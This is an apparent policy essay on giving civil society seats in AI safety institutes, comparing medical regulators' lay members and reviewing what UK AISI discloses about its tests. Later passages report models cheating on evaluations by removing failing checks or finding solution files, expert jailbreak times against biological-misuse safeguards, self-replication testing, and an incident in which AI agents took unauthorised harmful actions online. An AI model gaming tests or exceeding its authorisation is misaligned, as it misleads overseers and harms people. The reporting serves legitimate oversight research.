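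This finding is plausible, but it rests on interviews from early 2024, when the oldest institutes were a few months old. It describes the whole field of AI testing, much of which takes place inside companies, and does not show that UK AISI or its American counterpart chose tests to please anyone. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that company interests may also favour a quite different sort of test, the kind that looks for dangerous capabilities. Alarming results attract attention and advertise how powerful a model is, so developers have reason to promote them. He analyses incentives and offers no data, but if either account is right, an institute would benefit from members who ask whom a planned test would help.

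Seats would do little about the largest source of company influence, which is the ability to withhold a model. Davies told Computer Weekly that companies have all the leverage in a voluntary system "because they can simply decide to walk away". *Safety first?* therefore proposed legal powers for the institute, not board members. Outspoken members might even make access worse. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, points out that institutes need good relations with AI companies to examine their models, and a company that feared leaks might hold one back. Confidentiality rules could reduce that fear but probably not eliminate it.

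Non-profits also have their own funders and agendas. Renaissance Numérique's list of the 20 most common funders of the 130 organisations in the Stanford database includes Google, Microsoft and IBM as well as large philanthropic foundations. Leicht notes that many prominent testing organisations share funders with the policy groups that lobby for more testing, so the lobbyists are in effect seeking work for their sister organisations. Rob Reich, who spent a year at the American institute, said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that many small AI safety groups near San Francisco had formal or informal links to one foundation, Open Philanthropy.

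Shared funders do not prove that a group's judgement is bad. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* called that inference "guilt-by-association" and preferred to criticise specific decisions. The commenter thought a stronger concern was that evaluators might keep quiet for fear of losing access to models. A union or consumer group that does no testing would have no such access to lose, which is a modest argument for giving one a seat.

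How much industry funding matters depends on the member's role. A charity that takes money from Google may still know exactly how a benefits algorithm fails the charity's clients, but it would be an unconvincing counterweight to Google. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for dealing with this. It requires online platforms to prioritise reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", and Renaissance Numérique notes that organisations seeking that status must show they are independent of every platform provider. An institute could set the same condition for civil society seats and publish each member's main funders. The condition would exclude some capable organisations, and the rest might need public funding, which could make them reluctant to criticise the ministry that provides it.

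### Changing or burying the work

UK AISI exists by ministerial decision, without legislation, and Rost counts two changes to its mandate in its first 15 months. Ministers who can change an institute's work this easily can also stop it, or withhold a result they dislike. Outside members who heard of such plans early could object before ministers acted. Ministers who expected a public row would be more careful, so seats would protect the work. Rost comes closest to making this argument, since he treats the institute's weak foundations as a problem for its legitimacy and resilience.

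Recent history only partly supports the idea that outside members can protect an institute's remit. British ministers openly dropped bias from their institute's focus. Outside members could have demanded reasons sooner, but they would have had nothing secret to reveal. In the United States, the consortium did nothing visible to prevent the Commerce Department from changing the institute's remit. Advisers are unlikely to deter a minister who is willing to make such a change publicly and defend it.

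Seats would be more useful against institutes burying results, because outsiders cannot tell that an unpublished result exists. The AI Security Institute says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, which is surely true of some. An outsider cannot tell whether the institute withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was awkward, but a civil society member with access could.

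Civil society members would need security clearance to see secret material. Without it, they would not see the results that ministers can most easily hide, but if they had it, they could be prosecuted for describing those results in public. Vetting would also give the government influence over who sat on the board, and a campaigner with a record of embarrassing ministers might worry about being refused clearance.

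A publiccly unreleased report could still be visible to members if the institute kept a register of every test, which would partly solve this problem. Members do not need to see dangerous details, such as how to make a nerve agent, to notice that a report is missing. The register could list the model, the general subject, the date, and whether the institute had published the result, with a one-sentence reason for any result it withheld. Members without clearance could see most of the register, and one or two cleared members could check a sample of the reasons against the files. The cleared members could then say publicly whether they were satisfied, without saying why. The companies would need to accept that some outsiders would know which models were being tested, which may be commercially sensitive before a launch.

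### Whether outsiders make findings more credible

The last argument is that institutes should include independent groups because people are more likely to believe a finding if those groups took part in the work. An institute that cannot compel anyone has to persuade, so it needs people's trust. The Institute for Advanced Study reported that participants at the 2024 listening session suggested regular exchanges between government, academia, industry and civil society could increase trust.

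The readout offers no evidence for this, but researchers could gather some by showing people the same finding with and without a note that outside groups had helped choose the test, then asking how far they believed it. Openness might also be enough to make findings believable without any seats. Tech Policy Press' *AI will affect everyone's future. Its governance can't belong to a few* argues that rigorous analysis is not enough and that scientists must also publish, debate and revise their findings. A sceptical engineer would probably rather see the test than learn that a consumer group had discussed it, though the group's involvement might matter more to somebody who could not follow the test.

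More trust in an institute would be a bad outcome if its civil society members had changed nothing. Renaissance Numérique warns that consultation can provide a "varnish of democracy" for decisions officials have already made. In February 2024 more than 350 civil society organisations complained to the United Nations that it had limited them to virtual consultations and written comments at short notice during preparations for a summit. A permanent seat could also make decisions look more democratic than they are. The institute would print the member's logo in its annual report, and readers would assume that the member approved of the contents.

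Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro give an old example of seats without power. In 1789 the French king summoned delegates from the clergy, the nobility and the commoners. The commoners, or Third Estate, represented at least 97% of the population, but each order had one vote, so the other two could outvote them on anything. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro tell the story for its hopeful ending, in which the Third Estate stayed united and won reforms anyway. But those reforms came through a revolution, which civil society groups can rarely count on. Such groups can still refuse a seat whose terms forbid public dissent, and resign from one when officials ignore them, provided they say why.

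### Why some would leave the experts alone

Hardly anyone argues outright that civil society should stay out of the institutes. The case for a small expert body comes mainly from accounts of what has worked so far. In Iyer's summary, Araujo and colleagues found that being part of government gave the first institutes authority and access to models, and that a technical focus helped them attract specialists. The institutes also had little bureaucracy, perhaps because they had so little regulatory power. International organisations are often too slow for a field that changes this quickly. Araujo and colleagues saw some value in representation, but they suggested getting it by pairing the institutes with international bodies that already had it, which would leave the institutes small.

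Leicht adds a political reason for distance between testers and campaigners. Testing has had support from all sides because it seems scientifically neutral, but if testers are close to campaigners who use their results, opponents can dismiss both. He is writing about private testing organisations, which in his scheme would be businesses without a political mission. Institutes and civil society groups would commission tests from them. Non-profits would then direct some of the testing without having board seats, if they could pay for it.

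The worry about speed is reasonable if a board must approve individual tests or reports. UK AISI took six days to publish its Mythos findings, and a committee of fifteen would have struggled to meet in that time. A board that met four times a year to set priorities would not have delayed that work. In Europe, the Scientific Panel got to work faster than the much larger Advisory Forum, and size probably explains some of the difference. But the forum also lacks an express right to give advice without being asked, which would have held back a smaller body too.

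Outsiders already influence these institutes. Ministers set their remits, security agencies lend them staff, and companies decide which models most of them may examine. Anyone who defends the small expert institute has to explain why these influences harm its science less than a trade unionist with a seat would.

### Designs for seats

*How to design an AI ethics board*, a paper written for AI companies, sets out five choices that also apply to a public institute: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. People arguing about seats tend to focus on who sits on the board, but the other choices probably matter more, because a well-chosen member with no staff and no right to a reply will achieve very little.

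A single mixed board seats experts, companies and civil society together. Civil society members hear the technical arguments directly from the experts and can question them immediately, but the other members can outvote or outlast them. Europe's committee for AI standards, which translates the AI Act into technical requirements, is a mixed body. Renaissance Numérique names three organisations that represent civil society there, for consumers, trade unions and the environment. Participants in its meetings described standards work in general as opaque, complicated and dominated by industry. A mixed board for an institute would need to limit company seats, or perhaps exclude companies altogether, since they already have influence over the institute through their models.

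Another option is to keep the experts separate and give civil society its own council. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out a detailed version of this for a planned United Nations panel that would report on AI every year. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry would write the report. Civil society and industry would each have their own council. These councils would meet at least three times a year, comment on drafts from an early stage, and could add footnotes to the final text. A third council, of 40 member states, would approve the report.

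Separation keeps campaigners and companies out of the drafting while giving both an early look at the draft, and the footnotes leave a public record of dissent. However, any single state could add a footnote, and two-thirds of the states could rewrite the text, while the civil society council could add a footnote only if its members agreed unanimously. If the council had 15 members and each independently had a 90% chance of supporting a given footnote, all 15 would agree only about 21% of the time (0.9^15). Real members would influence one another, so the chance could be higher, but one stubborn or captured member could still block a footnote that all the others supported. An institute that copied the design should let a stated minority, such as a third of the council, publish a dissent. It would also have to adapt the process to secret results, which a panel that summarises research would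 rarely handle.

Pay and training would help with any of these arrangements. Renaissance Numérique found that organisations lack time as much as money. Many bodies want their advice at once, and few groups combine technical, legal and media skills. Funders mostly pay for specific projects and seldom for running costs, so an unpaid seat takes staff away from funded work. Small organisations, which are often closer to the people at risk, cannot spare the staff as large ones can. Paying ten members £50,000 a year each would cost £500,000, less than 1% of UK AISI's annual budget. To protect members who criticise it, the institute should fix their pay and terms in advance and have no power to cut either.

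Citizen panels avoid the problem of funders and reduce the problem of representation, because their members are ordinary people chosen at random who have no donors to please. The Belgian government held one on AI in 2024, when it chaired meetings of EU ministers. According to Renaissance Numérique, the organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people to reflect the population's mix of ages, genders and levels of education. The panel met over three weekends between February and April and agreed nine messages, on subjects such as jobs, monopolies and the environmental cost of AI. People who give up three weekends to discuss AI are still not quite typical of the population.

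An institute could not use messages this broad to decide what to test next month. A panel would do better with a narrower task, such as ranking ten possible harms after engineers explain what they can measure. It could not watch over the institute from year to year, because it disbands when its work is done. A panel every two or three years could set broad priorities, and a standing council could check whether the institute had followed them.

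An institute could also let outside members vote on priorities and leave test design to its staff. This answers the objection about technical training and keeps the board out of daily work. It also fits what participants at one of Renaissance Numérique's meetings said about public decisions generally, that civil society has the most room to act when people set the agenda and when they review the results, and the least when an institution formally approves a decision. But the staff could design tests that miss most of the point of a priority. If members voted for tests of manipulation, for example, the staff might test only in English, on young adults, in a single short conversation. Members should therefore see an outline of each major test and be able to comment on whom it covers, but not vote on how to score it. Afterwards, they should ask whether the test answered their question.

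The easiest reform is to require institutes to answer advice in writing. Renaissance Numérique found that people who respond to official consultations rarely learn how officials used their comments. An institute could promise to publish the advice it receives and, within a fixed time, say what it will do and why, removing sensitive details where necessary. Some officials will give bland answers, but because the answers are public, journalists can quote them and parliamentary committees can ask about them. If a harm the institute neglected later occurs, everyone can see who had raised it and how the institute responded.

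## What have public-interest seats achieved in other regulated fields?

No AI safety institute has given civil society a vote for long enough to measure the effect. The nearest comparison is medicine, where three regulators have had lay members (people who do not sit as doctors or scientists) for two decades or more.

Three regulators give lay people very different amounts of power. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically puts two on an expert advisory committee. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has two members from patients' organisations on its governing board of 35. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) must have a lay majority.

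### The FDA: two lay people among the experts

The FDA decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. Before a difficult decision, it may ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 such meetings between 2013 and 2022. On average, each had one patient representative and one consumer representative. The law requires the consumer representative, and the agency has appointed patient representatives since 1991.

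Consumer organisations can nominate candidates and ask to take part in the selection, according to an FDA (2024) notice. People can also nominate themselves. When the FDA (2026) began a national recruitment drive in September, it asked for consumer representatives who were active in consumer or community groups and could analyse technical data. The technical requirement addresses the objection that lay members cannot follow the science, but it also excludes most of the public. Training might allow more people to qualify. A presentation published by California's stem cell agency (CIRM, 2012) recommended that the FDA train both scientists and lay members in how to deliberate, and encourage representatives to report back to the groups they represent.

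Only some consumer representatives have a vote. Under *21 C.F.R. Subpart E* of the Code of Federal Regulations, voting members serve as individuals, even if an organisation nominated them. Non-voting consumer members must represent consumers in all deliberations, but they may vote only on procedural matters such as approving the minutes, according to the text reproduced by LegalFix. A member therefore gets either a vote or a mandate to represent consumers. An institute would face the same choice, and campaigners who ask for a voting seat may not realise that they could lose the right to speak for their organisation if they get one.

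Members without a vote may also lose interest. *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany* draws on interviews about the German committee that considers which medicines people can buy without a prescription. One non-voting member felt "not a real member", and some non-voting members reportedly missed most meetings. Committee members wanted to hear from consumers but thought consumers would find the science too hard, though even one of the voting experts admitted to having no idea how to vote on drugs for snakes or fish.

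Confidential data has been less of an obstacle. The FDA appoints its patient representatives as temporary government employees, which lets them see confidential information about the products they discuss. An AI safety institute could probably use the same arrangement to share companies' commercial secrets, though not classified material.

### Conflicts of interest that the rules miss

The FDA asks candidates for details of their investments, employment and research funding. These questions suit scientists, whose ties to drug companies are often direct, but a patient representative is more likely to help run a charity that takes money from them.

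Kanter and Mankowitz looked for such ties among 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives named in meeting records. They searched online for the representatives' roles in advocacy organisations and checked who had funded those organisations in the same year. At 38% of meetings, at least one lay representative was active in an organisation that a drug company funded. At 10.7%, the funder was the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. The share varied widely between committees, and reached 88.9% for consumer representatives on the nervous system drugs committee.

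These figures are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that an organisation had no drug company donors if they could not find any. They did not test whether the ties affected anyone's vote. But representatives often did not disclose the ties at the meetings, so observers would not have known about them. The FDA can grant a waiver that lets a member with such a tie take part, but it has never published these waivers. Its disclosure form covers such ties in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form.

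Consumer groups have also complained to the FDA that many consumer seats were empty or held by people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*. The groups have an interest in this complaint because they want more of those seats themselves, but their claim about empty seats is easy to verify.

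### Whether lay members changed FDA decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually follows its advisory committees' votes. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval and colleagues compared votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later decisions. The FDA followed 262 of 298 votes, or 88%, according to RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*. When the two disagreed, the agency was usually the one that favoured approval.

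However, the study did not separate the votes of lay members from those of experts. Kanter and Mankowitz note that at least 60% of votes are not unanimous, so one or two lay votes could sometimes decide the result. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often they do. Such a study would be fairly cheap, because the FDA publishes committee rosters and transcripts, and researchers could recount each vote without the lay members.

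There is more evidence about what committees discuss, and it is discouraging. *Assessing Perspectivalism in Patient Participation* (2018) analysed deliberations at 163 FDA drug committee meetings. It concluded that the patient and consumer programmes did not adequately ensure that patients' experiences entered the discussion or later policy. It also raised the possibility that such programmes marginalise patients further. The first finding suggests that including lay members does not guarantee that they will bring up harms experts miss. However, the study measured discussion, so it cannot rule out an effect on votes.

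A study of the FDA's medical device panels offers limited evidence that the mix of members affects votes. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) analysed 521 votes cast at 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016, comparing doctors with statisticians and with other experts, such as engineers, bioethicists and epidemiologists. After adjusting for other factors, the other experts had 2.36 times the doctors' odds of voting against a device rather than for it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.57). If a doctor had a 20% chance of voting against a device, one of these experts would have about a 37% chance.

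None of these people were lay representatives, so the result is better evidence for recruiting from several professions than for recruiting from the public. They also spoke about 213 fewer words per meeting than the doctors did. The paper describes them as more likely to vote against the majority, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment (p = 0.075).

The same transcripts suggest that people who speak from outside the panel get little attention. All 49 meetings included a public hearing, but only two included questions from voting members to patients who spoke at the hearing. Patients with a seat on the panel can at least continue speaking after the hearing ends.

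A seat on a committee is useful only if the committee meets, and the FDA can usually decide whether to call a meeting. Daval and colleagues found that its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. Counting all its committees, the agency held 38 meetings in 2024 and 11 between January and early November 2025, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* describes a nine-month gap in meetings that ended in May 2026, as the officials who had cut them back were leaving. During the gap, the representatives kept their seats but had no meetings to attend. Similarly, the EU's Advisory Forum had a legal right to advise on AI but no members to do so.

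### Britain's lay majority

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates fertility treatment and research on human embryos. In the 1990 Act that created the authority, Parliament limited the number of professionals on it rather than reserving seats for patients or campaigners.

Under the Act, the chair and deputy chair cannot be anyone who is or has been a doctor, has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or has taken part in decisions to fund research on them. Of the other members, at least a third but fewer than half must come from these groups, including at least one doctor and one person who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos. An authority with twelve members would therefore have exactly four professionals and eight lay people.

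The HFEA's lay members govern it, so they have much more power than an FDA representative. Its *Standing orders* (2026) include protocols for the committees to which it delegates licensing, and a code of conduct based on Britain's seven principles for holders of public office. The limit on professionals also addresses conflicts of interest, because it prevents the people the authority regulates from controlling it. But the limit does not guarantee that lay members represent the public, since ministers appoint the members and a lay member may be a lawyer or an accountant with no link to any patient group.

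There appears to be no published study of whether the lay majority has changed the HFEA's decisions. Such a study would be hard to do because the authority has had a lay majority from the start, leaving no earlier period for comparison. The Department of Health's *Triennial Review of the HFEA*, announced in 2015, examined whether the authority's functions were necessary and whether it operated efficiently, not whether the lay majority affected its decisions. Still, the HFEA has regulated a technical and morally contested field for more than 30 years under a lay majority, which is evidence that such a body can function.

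### The EMA: a place on the board, and a say in how to test

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union. Its board has 35 members, according to EMA's *Management Board*: one from each of the 27 member states, two each from the European Commission, the European Parliament and patients' organisations, and one each from doctors' and vets' organisations. The patients' representatives are full members, but with only two seats they can do little without support from other members.

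Under *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), the Commission draws up a list with appreciably more names than places. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, chooses from the list after consulting the Parliament. This makes it harder for one institution to pick only friendly advisers. The organisations do not have to be narrowly medical. PMLive's *EMA recruits patient voices for its management board* reports that one past pair came from the consumer organisation BEUC and from Eurordis, an alliance for people with rare diseases.

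There seems to be no study of what the patients' members have achieved on the European Medicines Agency's board. They sit with representatives of doctors and vets, one of whom, the head of a European doctors' association, won re-election as vice-chair in 2009. Applied Clinical Trials' *EMEA Re-Elects Vice-Chair and Discusses Budget for 2010* (2009) reported that the board approved a pilot around that time to let patients' and consumers' representatives attend meetings of the agency's drug safety group. Patients now have a permanent place on its drug safety committee, according to the European Patients' Forum's *The added value of a meaningful patient involvement at the EMA level*. The patients' members may have helped bring this about, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it.

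The best numbers come from another part of the EMA's work, advising companies on how to design clinical trials before they run them. The agency invites one or two patients to comment on some of the companies' requests for advice. For *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA*, Murphy, Bere and colleagues (2022) asked the staff who handled these requests to complete a survey after each one. They received 371 responses for 2017 to 2020, equal to 78% of the number of patients involved.

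Staff reported that the patient's comments led to changes in the final advice in 20% of cases (about 74). In 52%, the comments made the expert group think further, and in 15% the patient raised something the group had not considered. Patients commented most often on whether a trial was feasible, who should take part and which outcomes it should measure. When the advice did not change, the patient had usually already agreed with the company's plan.

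In 91% of cases, EMA staff contacted patients beforehand to explain the process. The agency also offers optional training days and online courses. Patients signed confidentiality agreements and declared their interests before the agency formally invited them. Even so, some of the 125 patients who answered the patient survey complained of complicated documents and short deadlines.

The results deserve some caution because EMA staff wrote the paper and supplied the data about their own agency's programme. They chose procedures where they expected a patient to be useful, and had no comparison group to show how often the experts would have reached the same advice alone. The paper also does not say whether the changes led to better trials. *Patient Engagement and Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Review*, a survey of practice around the world, says documentation of patients' impact is still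 limited, and relies on this same study for its main figures. But a change to an advice letter is more concrete than a general impression that someone was helpful, and most of the 74 are probably real.

### What carries over to AI

An FDA committee's vote matters because the agency can block a drug's sale. Most AI safety institutes have no such power, so a vote on whether a model is safe would have much less effect. Civil society members would do better to ask for influence over which risks an institute tests for, how it tests them and what it publishes.

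The EMA's trial advice is therefore a closer match than its board or the FDA's committees. The advice is voluntary and not binding, like most of what the institutes produce, and patients comment on the design of a test before anyone runs it. An institute planning a test of manipulation by chatbots could ask a group for older people which scams its members encounter and whether the test conversations resemble them. *Good and Bad Patient Involvement*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, similarly recommends fitting the form of involvement to the question and involving patients at the earliest stages. An institute can do all this without a civil society seat, but a standing member could make sure it keeps doing so and chooses the right people to ask.

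The second difference is that a drug has identifiable patients. Someone with multiple sclerosis knows what the disease is like and which side effects would be intolerable. General-purpose AI has hundreds of millions of users and affects people who never use it, so nobody can speak from experience about a whole model in the same way. The FDA's consumer representative, who represents the general public, is a closer equivalent, but the evidence for that role is weaker than for patients advising on trials. For a particular use of AI, such as screening job applicants, an institute could find people in a similar position to patients.

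An institute could also borrow the HFEA's limit on professionals, but it would have to define them differently, because Britain has no register of AI researchers like the one it keeps for doctors. The HFEA's other criteria are more useful because they concern what people have done. An equivalent rule might bar anyone who has worked for or helped to fund a leading AI developer from chairing the board, while reserving at least a third of the other places for people with that experience. The board would still have plenty of expertise, and the institute would still have its technical staff.

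Conflicts of interest would probably be worse in AI than in medicine. The drug industry has many companies, which helps to explain why 38% of FDA meetings had a lay member with financial ties to a drug company, but only 10.7% had one with ties to the company under review. CAISI examines unreleased models from only five companies. A charity funded by one of them would have a direct conflict in a large share of the institute's tests, and an interest in how its funder's few rivals did in the rest. An institute that asked only about members' personal finances, as the FDA mostly does, would miss these conflicts.

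## What do the institutes publish about their tests, and what do they hold back?

People need to know how an institute ran a test before they can question it, whether or not they have a seat on a board. An institute can publish some parts of its test method and withhold others. UK AISI, for example, offers its testing software for free and has released results from two years of work, but outsiders could not repeat its most sensitive tests.

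| Layer | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software framework | The code that sends tasks to a model and records what it does | Look for bugs, and run tests of their own |
| Description of tasks | The skill or harm the test covers, and the type of task | Judge whether the test fits the risk and what it leaves out |
| Test items | The actual questions, instructions and practice networks | Find wrong answers, vague wording and duplicates, and reuse the items |
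| Elicitation settings | Prompts, tools, attempts, computing budget, and whether safety filters were on | Judge whether the testers pushed the model hard enough |
| Scoring rules and graders | Marking schemes, and the instructions for any AI model that does the marking | Mark the answers again and compare |
| Transcripts | A record of everything the model received, wrote and did | See why the model succeeded or failed |
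| Results with uncertainty | Scores, numbers of tasks and attempts, and margins of error | Tell a real difference from chance |
| Rule for concluding | The result that would lead the institute to call a model dangerous | Check whether the conclusion follows from the result |
| What happened afterwards | Whom the institute told, and what they changed | Judge whether the test did any good |

A published score can mislead if another layer is missing. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of hiring software, which a firm might score on how many strong candidates it finds or on how well it filters out weak ones. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong, and the software picks 30 people, including 18 of the strong ones. It has found 90% of the strong candidates, but only 60% of its picks are strong, and a company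 could honestly advertise either number.

Scores can also hide cheating. The network warns that a model may look up answers online, remove a check it is failing, or find a solution file that the testers left behind. An automatic grader could count any of these as a success, so someone would have to read the transcript to catch it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its running list of posts.

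### Britain's open tools

The British institute began with a restrictive policy. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that details of its methodology were "kept confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation". It planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It did not say who might manipulate what, though the obvious worry is that a company could train its model to pass a test it had seen.

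The same document disclosed more about some tests than its own rule suggested. It described a test of whether a model gave teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent. If they were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. Anyone could build a rough copy of this test from the description, although the institute did not name the model or state how many times it had asked. The document disclosed less about biology, reporting that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years but printing none of the questions.

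Three months later, in May 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) released Inspect, the software it uses to build and run many of its tests, under an open-source licence that lets anyone use, read and change the code. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said she had approved the release herself.

An Inspect test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input for the model, such as a question, and usually a target, such as the correct answer. The solver is the code that gets an answer from the model. It may send the question once, or let the model run commands, read the results and try again. The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by a fixed rule or by asking another AI model to mark it. Inspect then combines the marks into an overall score.

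In a hacking test, for example, the dataset might describe 50 practice computers, each containing a hidden string of text. The solver would give the model a command line and a limited number of turns on each computer. The scorer would check whether the model found the string.

UK AISI has released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, along with some standard solvers and scorers. It has withheld its confidential datasets and some of the methods it uses to get a model to perform at its best. Outsiders can therefore install Inspect without knowing what UK AISI asked a model or how hard it tried to get an answer.

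The institute's own results show how much the solver can matter. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes an attempt to improve a leading model's scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best internal scaffold, it also needed only about 13% as much computing budget to succeed a quarter of the time. Someone who ran the same tasks with the same model and software but a standard scaffold would probably get a lower score than the institute did.

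In November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests. Allaire, who created Inspect, explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been building the same tests separately, which wasted work and left little room for peer review. The institute built the collection with two outside organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It began with dozens of tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, each run with a single command.

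Inspect Evals comes much closer to an open method, because outsiders get the dataset, the solver and the scorer together. But it contains open benchmarks, mostly written by other people, and leaves out the private tests UK AISI uses for the most dangerous capabilities. An outsider who finds a mistake in one of these benchmarks learns nothing about the institute's private biology questions.

By June 2026 the collection had more than 200 tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The Playbook is a guide to the equipment and working practices that a testing organisation needs besides Inspect. It has five parts:

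- Evaluate covers Inspect itself and how to make tests repeatable and comparable.
- Isolate explains how to contain a model while it runs code that nobody has checked.
- Connect deals with the link to the companies' models, including cost control and a record of who used what.
- Run describes the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
- Scale covers the use of supercomputers to host the largest models whose weights are public.

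This is useful to anyone setting up a laboratory. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. The institute acknowledges that it has opened only "parts of the research stack", and the Playbook links to code only where open code exists.

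UK AISI has also published general advice about its methods. Its October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. Light automated tests take a few days. If they suggest a worrying jump in ability, staff spend one to two weeks on tailored prompts and some expert attacks on the model. In serious cases, they spend several weeks on full expert testing and sometimes on studies with human users. The post also explains that AI graders mark answers using rubrics written by experts, and that staff check the graders against human marks.

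The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) followed this in July 2025 with *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which comes with a checklist. Under the protocol, testers should establish a baseline, run a pilot, fix obvious failures and try prompting techniques that might improve performance. The protocol shows what UK AISI considers careful work, but readers would need the settings from a particular model's test to check whether the institute worked that carefully on it.

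The institute's rule for drawing conclusions from test results is the hardest part to find. In October 2024 the institute said it eventually aimed to define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold. None of the posts it has listed since then appears to set out such thresholds. It may use some internally, but the public cannot check its conclusions against unpublished thresholds.

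### What the Trends Report discloses

The Trends Report is UK AISI's broadest account of its results and concentrates on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government said it wanted to strengthen transparency, build trust and give the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI.

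UK AISI did not name the models or companies behind its results. This matters most for safeguards. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, and timed how long an expert needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests for help with biological misuse. It took 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for the other. A university choosing a chatbot for its biology students would want to know which system was which.

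UK AISI defends leaving out model names by saying it wanted to show trends, not rank products. Names matter less for that purpose, but without them an outsider cannot compare the institute's score for a model with the score its developer published, or ask about any difference.

The institute described its tasks reasonably well. It used two private test sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. The best models scored about 60% higher than the biology experts, which implies a score of roughly 61%.

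Low expert scores could result from a very hard test or from errors in the marking, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the questions. UK AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so readers have to trust that its staff checked the marking.

The institute explained that an AI judge using two grading models marks laboratory instructions from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means an essential step is missing. Staff also had some of the instructions carried out in a real laboratory to check the marks, which is better evidence than most AI tests offer. The report omits the full marking schemes and the models' answers, so outsiders cannot re-mark the answers.

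The institute discloses its elicitation settings unevenly. Most results come from ten attempts at each task, and for the scaffold comparison it also reported the computing budget and the two weeks its staff had spent on improvements. It acknowledged that it may underestimate what models can do because it often cannot train a model further before testing it, does not use as much computing power as it could, and does not always build a custom scaffold.

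The institute was clearer about uncertainty than about anything else. For each model, it calculated the success rate on each task, so three successes in ten attempts gave 0.3. It then calculated the standard error, which measures how far the average success rate might be off by chance, as s/√n. Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks, and n is the number of tasks. With 36 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points.

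As the institute pointed out, this calculation assumes that each task is an independent piece of evidence. If the 36 tasks were really nine groups of four near-copies, and a model always did equally well on all four tasks in a group, there would be only nine independent pieces of evidence and the standard error would double to 10 points. Without the list of tasks, outsiders cannot check whether UK AISI's margins of error are too narrow for this reason.

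UK AISI published research in the journal *Science* on how AI persuades people, and a paper about RepliBench, its tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. The institutes publish much less about their biology and chemistry tests, presumably because the test material could help someone cause harm.

### When the institute names models

UK AISI has sometimes disclosed more about particular models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The business magazine Raconteur later counted 22 anonymised models alongside these two detailed evaluations. The institute named models more often in 2026, when it published cyber test results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3.

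The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026), one of its most detailed accounts, describes a cyber exercise in which AI agents took harmful action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute disclosed that it had left internet access open and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse, and that in some runs a badly configured prompt had led the agent to treat the task as impossible by legitimate means. The Trends Report has little this specific about elicitation settings such as these.

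The institute also published enough numbers for readers to work out how often each model took unauthorised actions. It ran the exercise 122 times and found such actions in ten runs. One of the ten involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, against one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, or 3%. The institute also disclosed that some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left online, which readers could not have learned from the percentages alone. The runs were therefore not fully independent, and an ordinary margin of error would make the comparison look more certain than it is.

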